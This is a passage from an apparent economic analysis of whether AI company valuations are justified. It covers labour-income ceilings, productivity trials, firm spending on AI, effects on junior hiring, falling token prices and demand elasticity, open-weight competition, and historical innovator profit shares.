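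The ratio can also fall quickly. According to the prospectus, Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. A cut of that size across the market would lower the ratio in the illustration from 20% to 12%, and AI revenue from $1.2 trillion to $720 billion. To keep revenue at $1.2 trillion, employers would have to give AI about 42% of the work it can do, instead of 25%.

Employers would probably hand over more work to AI at lower prices, since more tasks would be worth automating. The extreme combinations in the table are therefore unlikely. If AI costs only 5% of the wage, employers should be willing to hand over far more than 10% of the work, and if it costs 50%, plus the cost of checking its work, they have much less reason to hand over 60%.

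AI also affects labour income. If AI translates documents for a fifth of the usual price, human translators will have to accept less for similar work. A seller that charges 20% of a translator's wage would then receive 20% of a smaller amount. If this happens widely, estimates based on today's wages overstate the market, although general economic growth has the opposite effect.

### What the valuations need from the wage bill

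The illustration uses today's wages, but investors are waiting for revenue in the 2030s. If world labour income grows to $102 trillion by 2036, AI sellers would receive about $2 trillion at the same percentages.

Anthropic and OpenAI together need about that much to justify their valuations, which would leave nothing for Google, xAI, the Chinese developers or anyone else. The valuations therefore make sense only if the inputs are higher than in the illustration, or if much of AI revenue comes from something other than replacing paid work.

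AI sellers would together need 4.9% of the world's labour income to reach $5 trillion in revenue in 2036. They would get about that share if AI could do half of the world's work and employers gave it 40% of that half, paying a quarter of the old wage. None of these assumptions is outlandish, but together they mean that within ten years AI would be doing a fifth of all the work people are now paid for.

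### Why the wage bill may be too low a limit

Earlier business software made employees more productive but seldom did a job from start to finish. Brunicki argues that Claude can write code "end-to-end", so its market for coding is essentially the labour market for coding. If so, it makes sense to compare AI revenue with wages, even if AI companies only ever receive a small part of the wage bill.

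According to Damodaran, about 1,900 businesses were paying more than $1 million a year for Claude by the time of the prospectus, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier. A million dollars would pay for roughly ten well-paid employees, but these customers don't necessarily employ ten fewer people, because a company with thousands of programmers could spend as much on a tool they all use.

AI might also earn more than the wages it replaces. Suppose companies pay lawyers $100 per contract to review 1,000 contracts a year, and AI can review each one for $20. If AI does only the existing reviews, spending falls from $100,000 to $20,000. But there may be another 9,000 contracts that nobody thought worth $100 to check. If companies have AI review all 10,000, they spend $200,000, twice the original wage bill. The four-step formula excludes this extra spending because it counts only work that people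 are already paid to do.

The extra demand has to be very large, though, because after an 80% price cut customers must buy five times as much just to keep total spending the same. This is easier to imagine for software, where companies have long lists of programs they want, than for tax returns, which most people need once a year. New demand is a good reason not to treat the wage bill as a hard ceiling, but a $30 trillion market would require much more of it.

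### The big market delusion

Even a correct estimate of the market can mislead investors if they use it to value each company separately. Damodaran calls this the *big market delusion*. Suppose AI sellers will have $2 trillion of revenue between them, and five companies each persuade investors that they will win 40% of it. Justifying all five share prices would then take $4 trillion of revenue. Each price might look reasonable on its own, but the companies can earn at most half that amount between them. Someone who bought all five would probably lose money even if the market did reach $2 trillion.

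Anthropic's $30 trillion market-size estimate and the AI part of SpaceX's add up to $56.5 trillion, or about 90% of world labour income, because both count much of the same work. The estimates are consistent as long as each describes what all sellers combined could earn, but they conflict when investors use both to support both companies' share prices.

In *AI's Winners, Losers and Wannabes*, Damodaran traces the delusion partly to overconfidence. Big markets attract unusually confident founders and investors, who play down existing competitors and the new ones the same opportunity will bring in. They also focus on growth and put off working out how the business will make a profit.

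One of his cases is internet retail in 1999. Online shops had 0.5% of retail sales, but 289 internet companies listed their shares that year, and the average one closed its first day up 90%. Nolan adds that the 199 internet stocks tracked by Morgan Stanley were together worth $450 billion that October, or 21 times their sales. At $1.6 trillion on issued shares, Anthropic is priced at about 20 times its October revenue run-rate. It is in much better financial health than the 1999 companies, which were losing about 30 cents for every dollar of sales. Investors were right that online shopping would grow, and by 2024 it made up about 16% of US retail sales, but most of the companies they bought did not survive long enough to benefit.

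Online advertising in 2015 is another of Damodaran's cases, and it turned out better for investors in the largest companies. Alphabet and Meta took in about $425 billion from advertising in 2024. Yahoo, which had once hoped to dominate the market, sold its internet business in 2017 for about $4.5 billion. A very large market can therefore justify high prices for one or two companies, but investors have to pick the right ones.

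It is now harder to show that AI share prices suffer from the delusion. The $2 trillion or so that Anthropic and OpenAI need in 2036 is a lot for two companies, but it is not arithmetically impossible, as five market shares of 40% would be. Investors may also have begun to separate likely winners from losers. After the Nasdaq fell by nearly 6% in one day in early November, Damodaran (2026) suggested in *The AI Trade Deconstructed* that investors were becoming less willing to bid all AI companies up or down together.

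But the companies are competing for the same customers. Damodaran attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to OpenAI gaining market share and partly to some businesses moving to cheaper open models. Money that moves from Anthropic to OpenAI still counts as AI revenue and could help justify OpenAI's valuation. But when a business switches to an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run, it may pay for little more than the computing. AI still does the work, but most of the revenue Anthropic loses doesn't go to another model company.

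## What firms gain from AI and what they pay for it

Even without cheap rivals, AI sellers could not charge employers more than the work is worth to the employers. Suppose an employee costs a firm $100,000 a year and AI saves a tenth of her working time. That time is worth $10,000 a year, which is the most the firm should pay for the AI. It will normally pay much less, partly because some of the saved time will go on things that earn the firm nothing. If half the saved time goes into useful work and the AI costs $2,000 a year, the firm gains $3,000.

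The limit would be higher if AI also improved her work or did things she couldn't do.

### How much time AI saves

Randomised experiments compare similar people or tasks with and without AI, and their results vary widely. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports a randomised trial and compares it with earlier programming experiments, whose results range from a 55% cut in completion time with 2023 tools to a 19% increase with 2025 tools.

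The 19% increase comes from METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do. In early 2025 it had experienced open-source programmers choose tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. The data are compatible with a slowdown of anywhere from 2% to 39%. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment, in which 57 programmers worked on more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). AI cut the time by an estimated 18% for the ten who had taken part before and 4% for the 47 newcomers, but neither result rules out a small slowdown.

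METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. If a programmer leaves out all such tasks and submits only those that AI doesn't speed up, the experiment will show no savings even though AI saves her time.

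Even the first experiment is less conclusive than it looks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyses the experiment's 246 tasks and finds a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the definition of the average. AI may have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The range is wide because programmers did each task only once, with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way.

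The same paper argues that time saved means little without a count of the extra errors that get through. If AI saves $50 of time on each report but lets through one more error in every 20 reports, it is worth using only if an error costs less than $1,000. In an experiment with 128 employees of an industrial multinational, Klier (2026), in *Faster, Higher, Stronger?*, found that AI made people faster at all three kinds of office work tested but lowered quality in one of them, looking for information. Quality improved in the other two, presenting knowledge and creating something new.

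Results from customer service are more consistently positive. Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026) cites a study of 5,172 support agents in which AI raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%, with the largest gains among less experienced staff. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) finds that when the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen agents, the weaker agents improved most.

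The largest of these trials in general office work covered 7,137 people in 66 organisations. Frontier reports that those who actively used an AI assistant spent about two fewer hours a week on email, but it detected no wider change in how people divided their time. Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week, so the time saved would be worth up to $5,000 a year for the employee on $100,000.

### How many firms and employees use AI

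About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. But *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) puts the overall share at 78%, based on a survey of senior executives, and 56.8% of businesses that use the payments company Ramp paid for AI in October. The estimates probably differ mostly because the Census Bureau counts many small firms that the other sources are likely to miss.

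A business can also count as using AI when its staff use it very little. In the third quarter of 2026, the polling company Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Frequent users told Gallup that they spent less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in collaboration or mental effort (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*).

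In a separate national survey, 45.2% of employed US adults said they used generative AI for work in May 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). They used it for 6.3% of all working hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of all hours. If users work average hours, each saves about 5%, or two hours a week, which happens to match the email trial. But these figures are self-reported, and METR has found that programmers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be unreliable.

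### Why faster work may not raise profit

A firm that pays 100 employees $100,000 each has a wage bill of $10 million. If AI saves all of them 5% of their time, the firm gains labour time worth $500,000 but still pays $10 million in wages. Its profit rises only if it sells more, charges more or employs fewer people. Otherwise, the AI bill makes it slightly worse off.

AI coding tools can make programmers more productive without raising their firm's software output by as much. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found this in 718 firms that adopted the tools at different times, using records of code changes, task lists and calendars. With AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little help, the obstacle was code review, in which colleagues check each change before release. Reviews took longer and more changes needed corrections. If reviewers can approve ten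 changes a week, a team that used to write ten and now writes 15 still releases ten.

Firms can fix a bottleneck like this by moving people from writing code to reviewing it, or by automating more of the review. The study therefore shows a delay rather than a permanent limit, though nobody knows how long the delay will last.

The consulting firm McKinsey found a similar gap when it surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Of the respondents, 80% said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% saw any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Just 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant. Nearly three quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the others. Redesigning work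 may be why they earned more, but well-run companies might be more likely both to reorganise and to make money.

The 37% is weak evidence either way. Few managers can separate AI's effect on profit from everything else that happened in the year, and when all the firms in an industry save money, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers. The figure does suggest that most employers are buying AI in the hope of future profit rather than because they have already seen it in their accounts. They may cut back on AI if the profit doesn't come.

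### What firms spend per employee

Payment records don't depend on people's opinions of what AI is worth. Ramp handles card payments and bills for more than 70,000 US businesses, and its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) ranked them in June by AI spending per employee. The October figures come from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

| Businesses, by AI spending per employee | Monthly spending per employee, published in June | Monthly spending per employee, October | October's rate over a year |
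|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | $7,449 | $10,200 | about $122,000 |
| Top 10% | $611 | $801 | about $9,600 |
| Median | $11.38 | $16.32 | about $196 |

The median firm spends about as much per employee as one basic subscription costs, or 0.2% of a $100,000 salary. Similarly, more than half of the executives surveyed by Barrero and colleagues expected to spend no more than $200 per employee in 2026. The average was $2,068 because a few firms spend far more. The survey question also covered hardware, training and IT support, so not all of that money goes to AI sellers. Multiplying the average by the number of private employees gives about $280 billion, or 1.7% of all US employee compensation.

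AI spending is highest for software engineers. Engineering departments accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Scale Venture Partners, an investment firm, surveyed startups and found average spending of $1,040 per engineer a month, or 4.2% of payroll if an engineer costs $25,000 a month. The median was $577, or 2.3%. The top 1% of firms in Ramp's data spend the equivalent of 41% of that $25,000 on AI per employee each month. By March 2026, Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, had seen the first extreme cases in which a user spent more on AI in a month than a junior developer earns.

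If AI costs 4.2% of payroll, it pays for itself by saving each engineer about ten hours every six weeks, which is easy to believe. At 41%, it has to make engineers far more productive or do work the firm would otherwise hire people for. Firms that spend this much presumably think it does, but many are technology companies backed by venture capital, and their investors may tolerate years of spending that a profitable manufacturer would not.

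AI sellers depend heavily on these customers. Kharazian calculates from Ramp's data that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and spending outside technology, finance and technical services is growing slowly. Customer service is an exception. Its share of classified spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, but it can often use cheaper models. In McKinsey's survey, a fifth of respondents said that running costs had limited their use of AI.

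Total AI spending by Ramp's customers rose by only 1.65% in October, and their spending on Anthropic's metered services rose by 0.5%. Anthropic's revenue run-rate grew by about 7% a month between July and October. These figures may be consistent, because Ramp's data exclude foreign customers and probably miss many large companies that buy Claude through cloud marketplaces. One month also doesn't establish a trend. But if Ramp's customers are typical of American business, Anthropic's growth now depends heavily on buyers elsewhere.

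Some of the money comes from software budgets instead of wages, so firms can pay for AI without cutting jobs. Almost a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with AI coding tools.

### Whether AI is replacing workers

Damodaran's highest market estimates assume that AI broadly replaces workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has the most detailed employment evidence, drawn from the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million US workers up to June 2026. It found no widespread job losses. Employment in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, compared with 6% for all workers in the sample.

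The exception is workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with tasks.

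Fortune reports that Google economists attributed the first version of this finding, published in 2025, to interest rates. That explanation is now less convincing, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and remains after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to them. Three other doubts are harder to dismiss: the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller effect. The researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

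Evidence from France is similar. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) finds that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no visible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), so at least part of the Canadian fall must have another cause. A weak market for young workers would lower hiring in both kinds of job, but the American and French results depend on the difference between more and less exposed jobs.

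Studies that compare firms disagree more sharply. Kharazian (2026), in *Does AI eliminate jobs?*, combined Ramp's payment records with workforce data for more than 21,000 US firms and found that employment grew by 10% at firms that adopted AI, and that entry-level hiring grew too. But expanding firms have more money for new tools and might have hired anyway. An adopter might also grow by taking customers from rivals, which then employ fewer people. AI could therefore raise employment at the firms that buy it while lowering it across an occupation.

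*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) measured each listed company's exposure to AI agents by how closely its share price had moved with weekly agent use, then compared this with 34.8 million job advertisements. Firms with one standard deviation more exposure had 2.11% lower growth in advertisements over the next six months, mainly for non-senior jobs. General AI use had no such effect once the study accounted for agents. This fits the payroll evidence, but a share price can move with agent use for reasons other than automation. If investors expect AI to take a software company's customers, its shares may fall and it may hire less without having automated any jobs.

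Companies describe a slow adjustment. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 firms that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. Anthropic has an interest in how its product's effects on jobs appear, but McKinsey's survey gives a similar picture. In that survey, 14% of respondents said AI had contributed to a smaller workforce in the past year, though 32% had expected this a year earlier. For the next year, 39% expect AI to contribute to a smaller workforce.

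Most AI use still seems to involve a person at work. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday accounted for 6.3% of businesses' weekly AI use in the third quarter of 2026, down from 9.8% in late 2025. If agents were working around the clock, Sunday's share would be closer to 14%. The test is not decisive, because an agent that processes invoices without supervision would also be busiest on weekdays, when invoices arrive.

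AI has most likely reduced junior hiring in some occupations without yet lowering total employment. This frees only a small amount of pay that employers could spend on AI, because they save nothing on the experienced people they keep.

### The value of saved time against the revenue required

Saving 2.2% of all working hours in the United States would be worth about $370 billion a year at average pay. The $280 billion that private firms expect to spend on AI in 2026 is already about three quarters of that. Both figures are rough. AI users earn more than average, so their time is worth more, and the survey of workers doesn't count work that AI agents do without them. But the comparison suggests that spending can't rise many times over unless the gains rise too.

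If office workers receive half of all labour income worldwide, which is probably an overestimate, they would earn about $51 trillion a year by 2036. If AI saves 10% of their time, as in the example of the employee on $100,000, the savings would be worth $5.1 trillion a year. Employers would have to pay AI sellers nearly all of that to reach the $5 trillion that Damodaran's calculation requires in 2036. The table shows what sellers would receive if employers paid them a smaller share.

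| Office workers' time saved | Value in 2036 | Sellers receive 20% of it | Sellers receive 50% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.6 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| 10% | $5.1 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| 30% | $15.3 trillion | $3.1 trillion | $7.7 trillion |

Anthropic and OpenAI need about $2 trillion in revenue between them. If AI saves 10% of working time, they could earn that much only if they received about 40% of the value of the time saved and other sellers received little. Employers would have to pay less if private users bought subscriptions or if AI did work that nobody does now.

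The $2 trillion equals about 4% of office workers' pay in 2036. The average software startup in Scale Venture Partners' survey already spends roughly that share of its engineers' pay on AI. To reach $2 trillion, all office employers, including insurers and town halls, would have to spend at that rate. Reaching $5 trillion would require them to spend more than twice as much.

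## Falling prices, rising use and competition

Employers could give AI far more work than they do now without spending more on it, because AI is getting cheaper quickly. Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, so a price cut raises revenue only if use rises by a larger factor than the price falls. Suppose a company sells 1,000 units of AI work at $10 each, for $10,000, and then cuts the price tenfold to $1:

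- If use rises fivefold, it sells 5,000 units for $5,000, and its revenue halves.
- If use rises thirtyfold, it sells 30,000 units for $30,000, and its revenue triples.

*Price elasticity* is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, revenue stays the same whatever the price. For large price cuts the effect compounds:

new use ÷ old use = (old price ÷ new price)ᵉ

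Here e is the elasticity. A tenfold price cut raises use fivefold if the elasticity is 0.7, and thirtyfold if it is about 1.5.

### How fast AI is getting cheaper

The cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). The paper tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score over three years on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's small model GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall.

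Part of that fall probably came from a business decision. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July 2026, five weeks after announcing the model (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). Roodman and Bye seem to have used the reduced price, because their "just under 18 months" fits the date of the cut better than the date of the announcement. At Luna's original price, the fall would have been about 145-fold.

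Nils Lehr, a reader of their article, objected that investors subsidise AI prices. OpenAI did spend $2.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025, but even if prices were 2.6 times too low as a result, that would explain less than five months of the decline when prices are falling 13-fold a year.

Other estimates of the price decline are much lower. Chakravorti (2026), in *The short seller's argument*, says that open-weight models are pushing inference prices down by 30% to 50% a year, but gives no method. Both figures could be right, because they may measure different things. The 13-fold figure is for a fixed level of ability and, as TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out, does not measure the average price of AI. The lower figure may be closer to what buyers pay. Similarly, a phone as good as the best one of 2016 now costs very little, but people who buy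 the latest phone still pay a lot.

The best evidence on what buyers pay comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every major company. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reconstructs its weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026. For a model of fixed ability, the price of a *token*, the small piece of text sellers use to measure usage, fell by 71% a year, but the average price buyers paid per token fell by only 17% a year.

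The table shows how fast use would have to grow for revenue to rise by 31% a year, the rate Anthropic and OpenAI must each sustain for a decade to justify their valuations.

| What the estimate measures | Yearly fall in price | Yearly growth in use needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score | 92% (13-fold) | 17-fold | Roodman and Bye |
| Price per token at a given ability | 71% | 4.5-fold | Zhang and colleagues |
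| Inference prices, method not stated | 30–50% | 1.9- to 2.6-fold | Chakravorti |
| Average price paid per token | 17% | 1.6-fold | Zhang and colleagues |

In the top two rows, "use" means work adjusted for the model's ability, so a token from a better model counts for more. This makes growth in use easier to achieve than it looks, because use rises when buyers switch to a better model, even if they use no more tokens.

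### Why buyers' bills have not collapsed

Buyers have taken most of the improvement as better models rather than lower prices. Suppose a developer pays $5 for a million tokens from a good model. At the rates Zhang and colleagues found, an equally capable model would cost $1.45 a year later, but the average buyer would move to a better one and pay $4.15.

Sellers also rarely change the price of a model once it is on sale. List prices changed in only 3.5% of the weekly observations, and when a widely used model's price changed, it was as likely to go up as down. Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek each raised a model's low launch price after developers had adopted it. Prices for top models have been fairly steady too. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 at its predecessor's price of $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written.

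Better models can also use more tokens for each task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the most advanced models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold. A company that always uses the best model can therefore pay more over time, even as older capabilities become much cheaper.

This pattern can support growing revenue only while buyers want the extra ability. Once a model can sort invoices well enough, a firm has little reason to pay for a better one, and its bill for that work will fall with the price. Roodman and Bye found that the decline slows with time. The cost of achieving a given benchmark score drops by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it, but by 32% a quarter two years later.

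### How much use responds to price

AI use has grown. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites an estimate that all providers together were processing 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second, and that this was growing around tenfold a year. Much of this use, such as the summaries in Google's search results, brings in no direct payment.

Traffic from developers who build on Google's models has grown more slowly. It rose about 4.6-fold in a year, from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 (PYMNTS, *Pichai Says Gemini App Has 650 Million Downloads*) to nearly 32 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

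Comparing these growth rates with sales gives a rough check on prices. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue rose about sixfold over a similar one-year period, from a rate of roughly $19 billion to $118 billion. If their token volume rose tenfold, revenue per token fell by more than a third, far less than a 13-fold fall. If volume rose only 4.6-fold, revenue per token rose by more than a third.

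But growth in use doesn't show that demand is elastic. OpenRouter's traffic rose from 12 billion tokens a week to 164 trillion in under three years, while the average price fell by about 40%. A price cut of that size couldn't plausibly have caused a more than 13,000-fold increase. Most of it must have come from OpenRouter's own growing popularity and from better models and new products such as coding agents, which would have led buyers to use far more AI even if prices had stayed the same.

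Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of price, and their estimates range from about 0.7 to 2:

- Comparing models of similar ability but different prices gives about 0.7.
- Following models whose own prices changed gives 0.87, though anything from 0.36 to 1.49 fits the data.
- Working back from sellers' profit margins gives 1.4 to 1.9, on the assumption that they set prices to maximise profit.

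The lowest estimate, an elasticity of 0.7, is hard to believe for a single model because sellers would soon notice that they could earn more by raising prices. A 10% price rise would reduce use by about 6% and increase revenue by 3%, while also lowering spending on computing. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this estimate is too low because expensive models have advantages that benchmarks miss.

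The whole industry's elasticity could still be below 1. When one model gets cheaper, it draws some of its new customers from other models, which wouldn't happen if every seller cut prices together. But the long-run response could be larger than these estimates, which cover only weeks or months, because cheap AI may make possible products that take years to build. Nobody has a good estimate of how total spending on AI responds to price, though this matters more to the valuations than the elasticity of any single model.

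### Competition from new models

AI companies compete mostly by releasing better models. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model on OpenRouter loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its initial rise and 96% within a year. Newer models from rival companies take about four fifths of the lost share, and the developer's own newer models take between a tenth and a third, depending on the method. Price cuts on older models explain almost none of the loss.

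A model can lose market share without losing much revenue if the market grows fast enough. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical leading model's first year, so a model still on sale at the end of that year was earning almost as much as before. If the market had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, the same model's sales would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

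This leaves little time to recover the cost of a model. A seller that keeps 60% of revenue after the cost of answering requests must reach sales of about $3 billion a year within a month or so of launch to recover $1 billion in development costs. Most developers reuse much of the work in their next model, so this calculation overstates the sales they need.

OpenRouter's data also overstate how easily customers leave, because its users can switch models by changing one line of code and the data don't cover large companies with negotiated contracts. But programming, where models lose share fastest, accounts for most of the business spending on AI in Ramp's records. Large buyers have the most to gain from switching, because the savings on a big bill quickly outweigh the work of testing a new model.

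### Price cuts and open-weight models

Sellers competed on price in the summer and autumn of 2026. *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (Chang, 2026) reports that in July Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was considering a 75% price cut for the company's flagship software to counter Claude and cheap Chinese alternatives. Two weeks later, OpenAI cut prices on two of its smaller models, Luna and Terra, by up to 80% (Chowdhury, 2026, *AI just got cheaper*). In an OpenAI chart that Woolf reproduces, Luna at its old price offered worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which may explain the cut.

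At a demand elasticity of 0.7, an 80% cut in Luna's price would roughly triple its use and reduce its revenue by almost 40%. At an elasticity of 2, use would rise 25-fold and revenue fivefold.

The cuts then spread to more capable models. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagships within hours of each other in September. By October OpenAI was gaining ground on Anthropic, according to the headline of *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

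Open-weight models limit what anyone can charge for older abilities. Rival companies can sell access to the same model, so its price tends towards the cost of computing. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that sellers of Meta's open Llama 3 models were charging less than twice what the chips cost to rent, which left less than half the price to cover everything else. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues use a median gross margin of 73% for the models they study.

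The best open-weight models trail the leading ones by some months. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that even those small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind. The gap between open-weight and leading models nearly vanished in 2024 but reopened in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

Stanford HAI also gives ratings from a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model scored 1,503, OpenAI's 1,481 and DeepSeek's 1,424. On this scale, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time. Such small differences would not justify charging much more for ordinary questions, though they may matter more in long tasks, where errors accumulate.

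Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because the leading companies' models are also becoming cheaper at any given level of ability. This is a good reason to expect those companies to keep their customers, but it is less reassuring for investors, because a company that keeps a customer by cutting its price 80% also loses 80% of the revenue from that customer unless the customer uses more.

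### How much goes to cloud and chip companies

AI sellers must also pay suppliers out of their revenue. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $30.7 billion, and its operating profit rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its operating margin therefore rose from about 24% to 36%.

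Anthropic spent 58 cents of every dollar of third-quarter revenue on computing. If its suppliers earned Google Cloud's margin on that spending, they made about 21 cents of operating profit per dollar of Anthropic's revenue, compared with Anthropic's own 8 cents before donation charges. Chip makers earned a further profit. Google Cloud's average margin may not apply to a customer as large as Anthropic, but the suppliers' profit would exceed Anthropic's even if it were half this estimate.

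### Reasons sellers might keep their pricing power

Buyers care a great deal about having the best model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an advantage of one standard deviation in ability, about what the leading models gain in a year, multiplies a model's share of use by about fifteen. To match the leader's use, a rival a year behind would have to charge about a quarter as much if the price elasticity is 2, or a fiftieth as much if it is 0.7. Its revenue would then also be only a quarter or a fiftieth of the leader's. Open-weight models could therefore do much of the world's AI work but bring in little of the revenue.

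Closer ties with customers could make this advantage last longer. *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* argues that AI products built around a client's own data will be harder to replace, especially if the client is protective of that data. For basic products, it predicts that the companies with the lowest costs will have the advantage. The first claim is plausible for a bank that has spent a year connecting Claude to its records, but it can't be tested with OpenRouter's data because such customers mostly buy elsewhere. The nine-fold growth in spending by Anthropic's existing customers is consistent with the claim, but those customers may simply like the current model.

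Scarce computing capacity might also hold prices up. In May Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. If the price elasticity of demand were 1, prices would have to nearly triple in a year to bring demand down to capacity. More efficient models reduce this pressure on prices. Capacity for AI agents' long tasks has also grown faster, by 4.6-fold in a year according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI expected a shortage to make the best models more expensive while ordinary users moved to smaller ones.

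However, a chip shortage helps the companies that control the chips, and model companies rent most of theirs. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter because it needed more capacity than it had reserved. Its long contracts would help it if rental prices kept rising and hurt it if prices fell.

The most ambitious argument is that a company with the best AI model could use it to speed up its own research and build the next model sooner, so its lead would grow. AI companies are trying to do this. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring. But Zhang and colleagues find that when a developer pulls ahead of the other leading companies, its lead shrinks by 40% to 50% a year. If faster research were already giving one company a lasting advantage, leads should be growing. The effect might appear later, when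 AI does more of the research, but rivals will have capable models too.

### What the 2026 figures favour

The 2026 figures support the optimists' view of revenue but the sceptics' view of profit. Combined sales at Anthropic and OpenAI grew about sixfold in a year when prices fell steeply, so falling prices have not yet shrunk the market. The 13-fold figure does not imply that revenue will collapse.

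But Damodaran's August calculation also requires an operating margin of about 40%. Anthropic's margin was far below that in the third quarter, when its models were among the best available and computing was scarce. Its high spending on training may explain more of the gap than low prices do, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer that stopped releasing new models would lose about 87% of its market share in a year.

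Margins could improve if weaker competitors ran out of money and the survivors needed fewer new models to stay ahead. They would still have trouble raising prices for older abilities, because an open-weight model remains available even if the company that made it goes bankrupt.

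## How much earlier innovators kept of the value they created

Sellers and users share the gain from a useful invention, and users have usually received nearly all of it. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that US innovators kept only 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Joseph Schumpeter had argued that a firm with a new idea earns extra profit until its rivals catch up. Nordhaus counted only this extra profit, which excludes a normal return on the firm's capital.

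### How Nordhaus estimated the share

Nobody records the value of an innovation, so Nordhaus inferred the share innovators kept from national data on prices, productivity and profits in US business outside farming. For example, if a new process cuts the cost of making a lamp from $100 to $90 and rivals copy it at once, the price also falls by $10 and buyers get the whole gain. If the price falls by only $9.30, the inventor keeps 70 cents, or 7% of the gain. If innovators across the economy kept much of the gain, prices would fall less than costs, and profits would rise with productivity. In the US data, prices followed costs closely.

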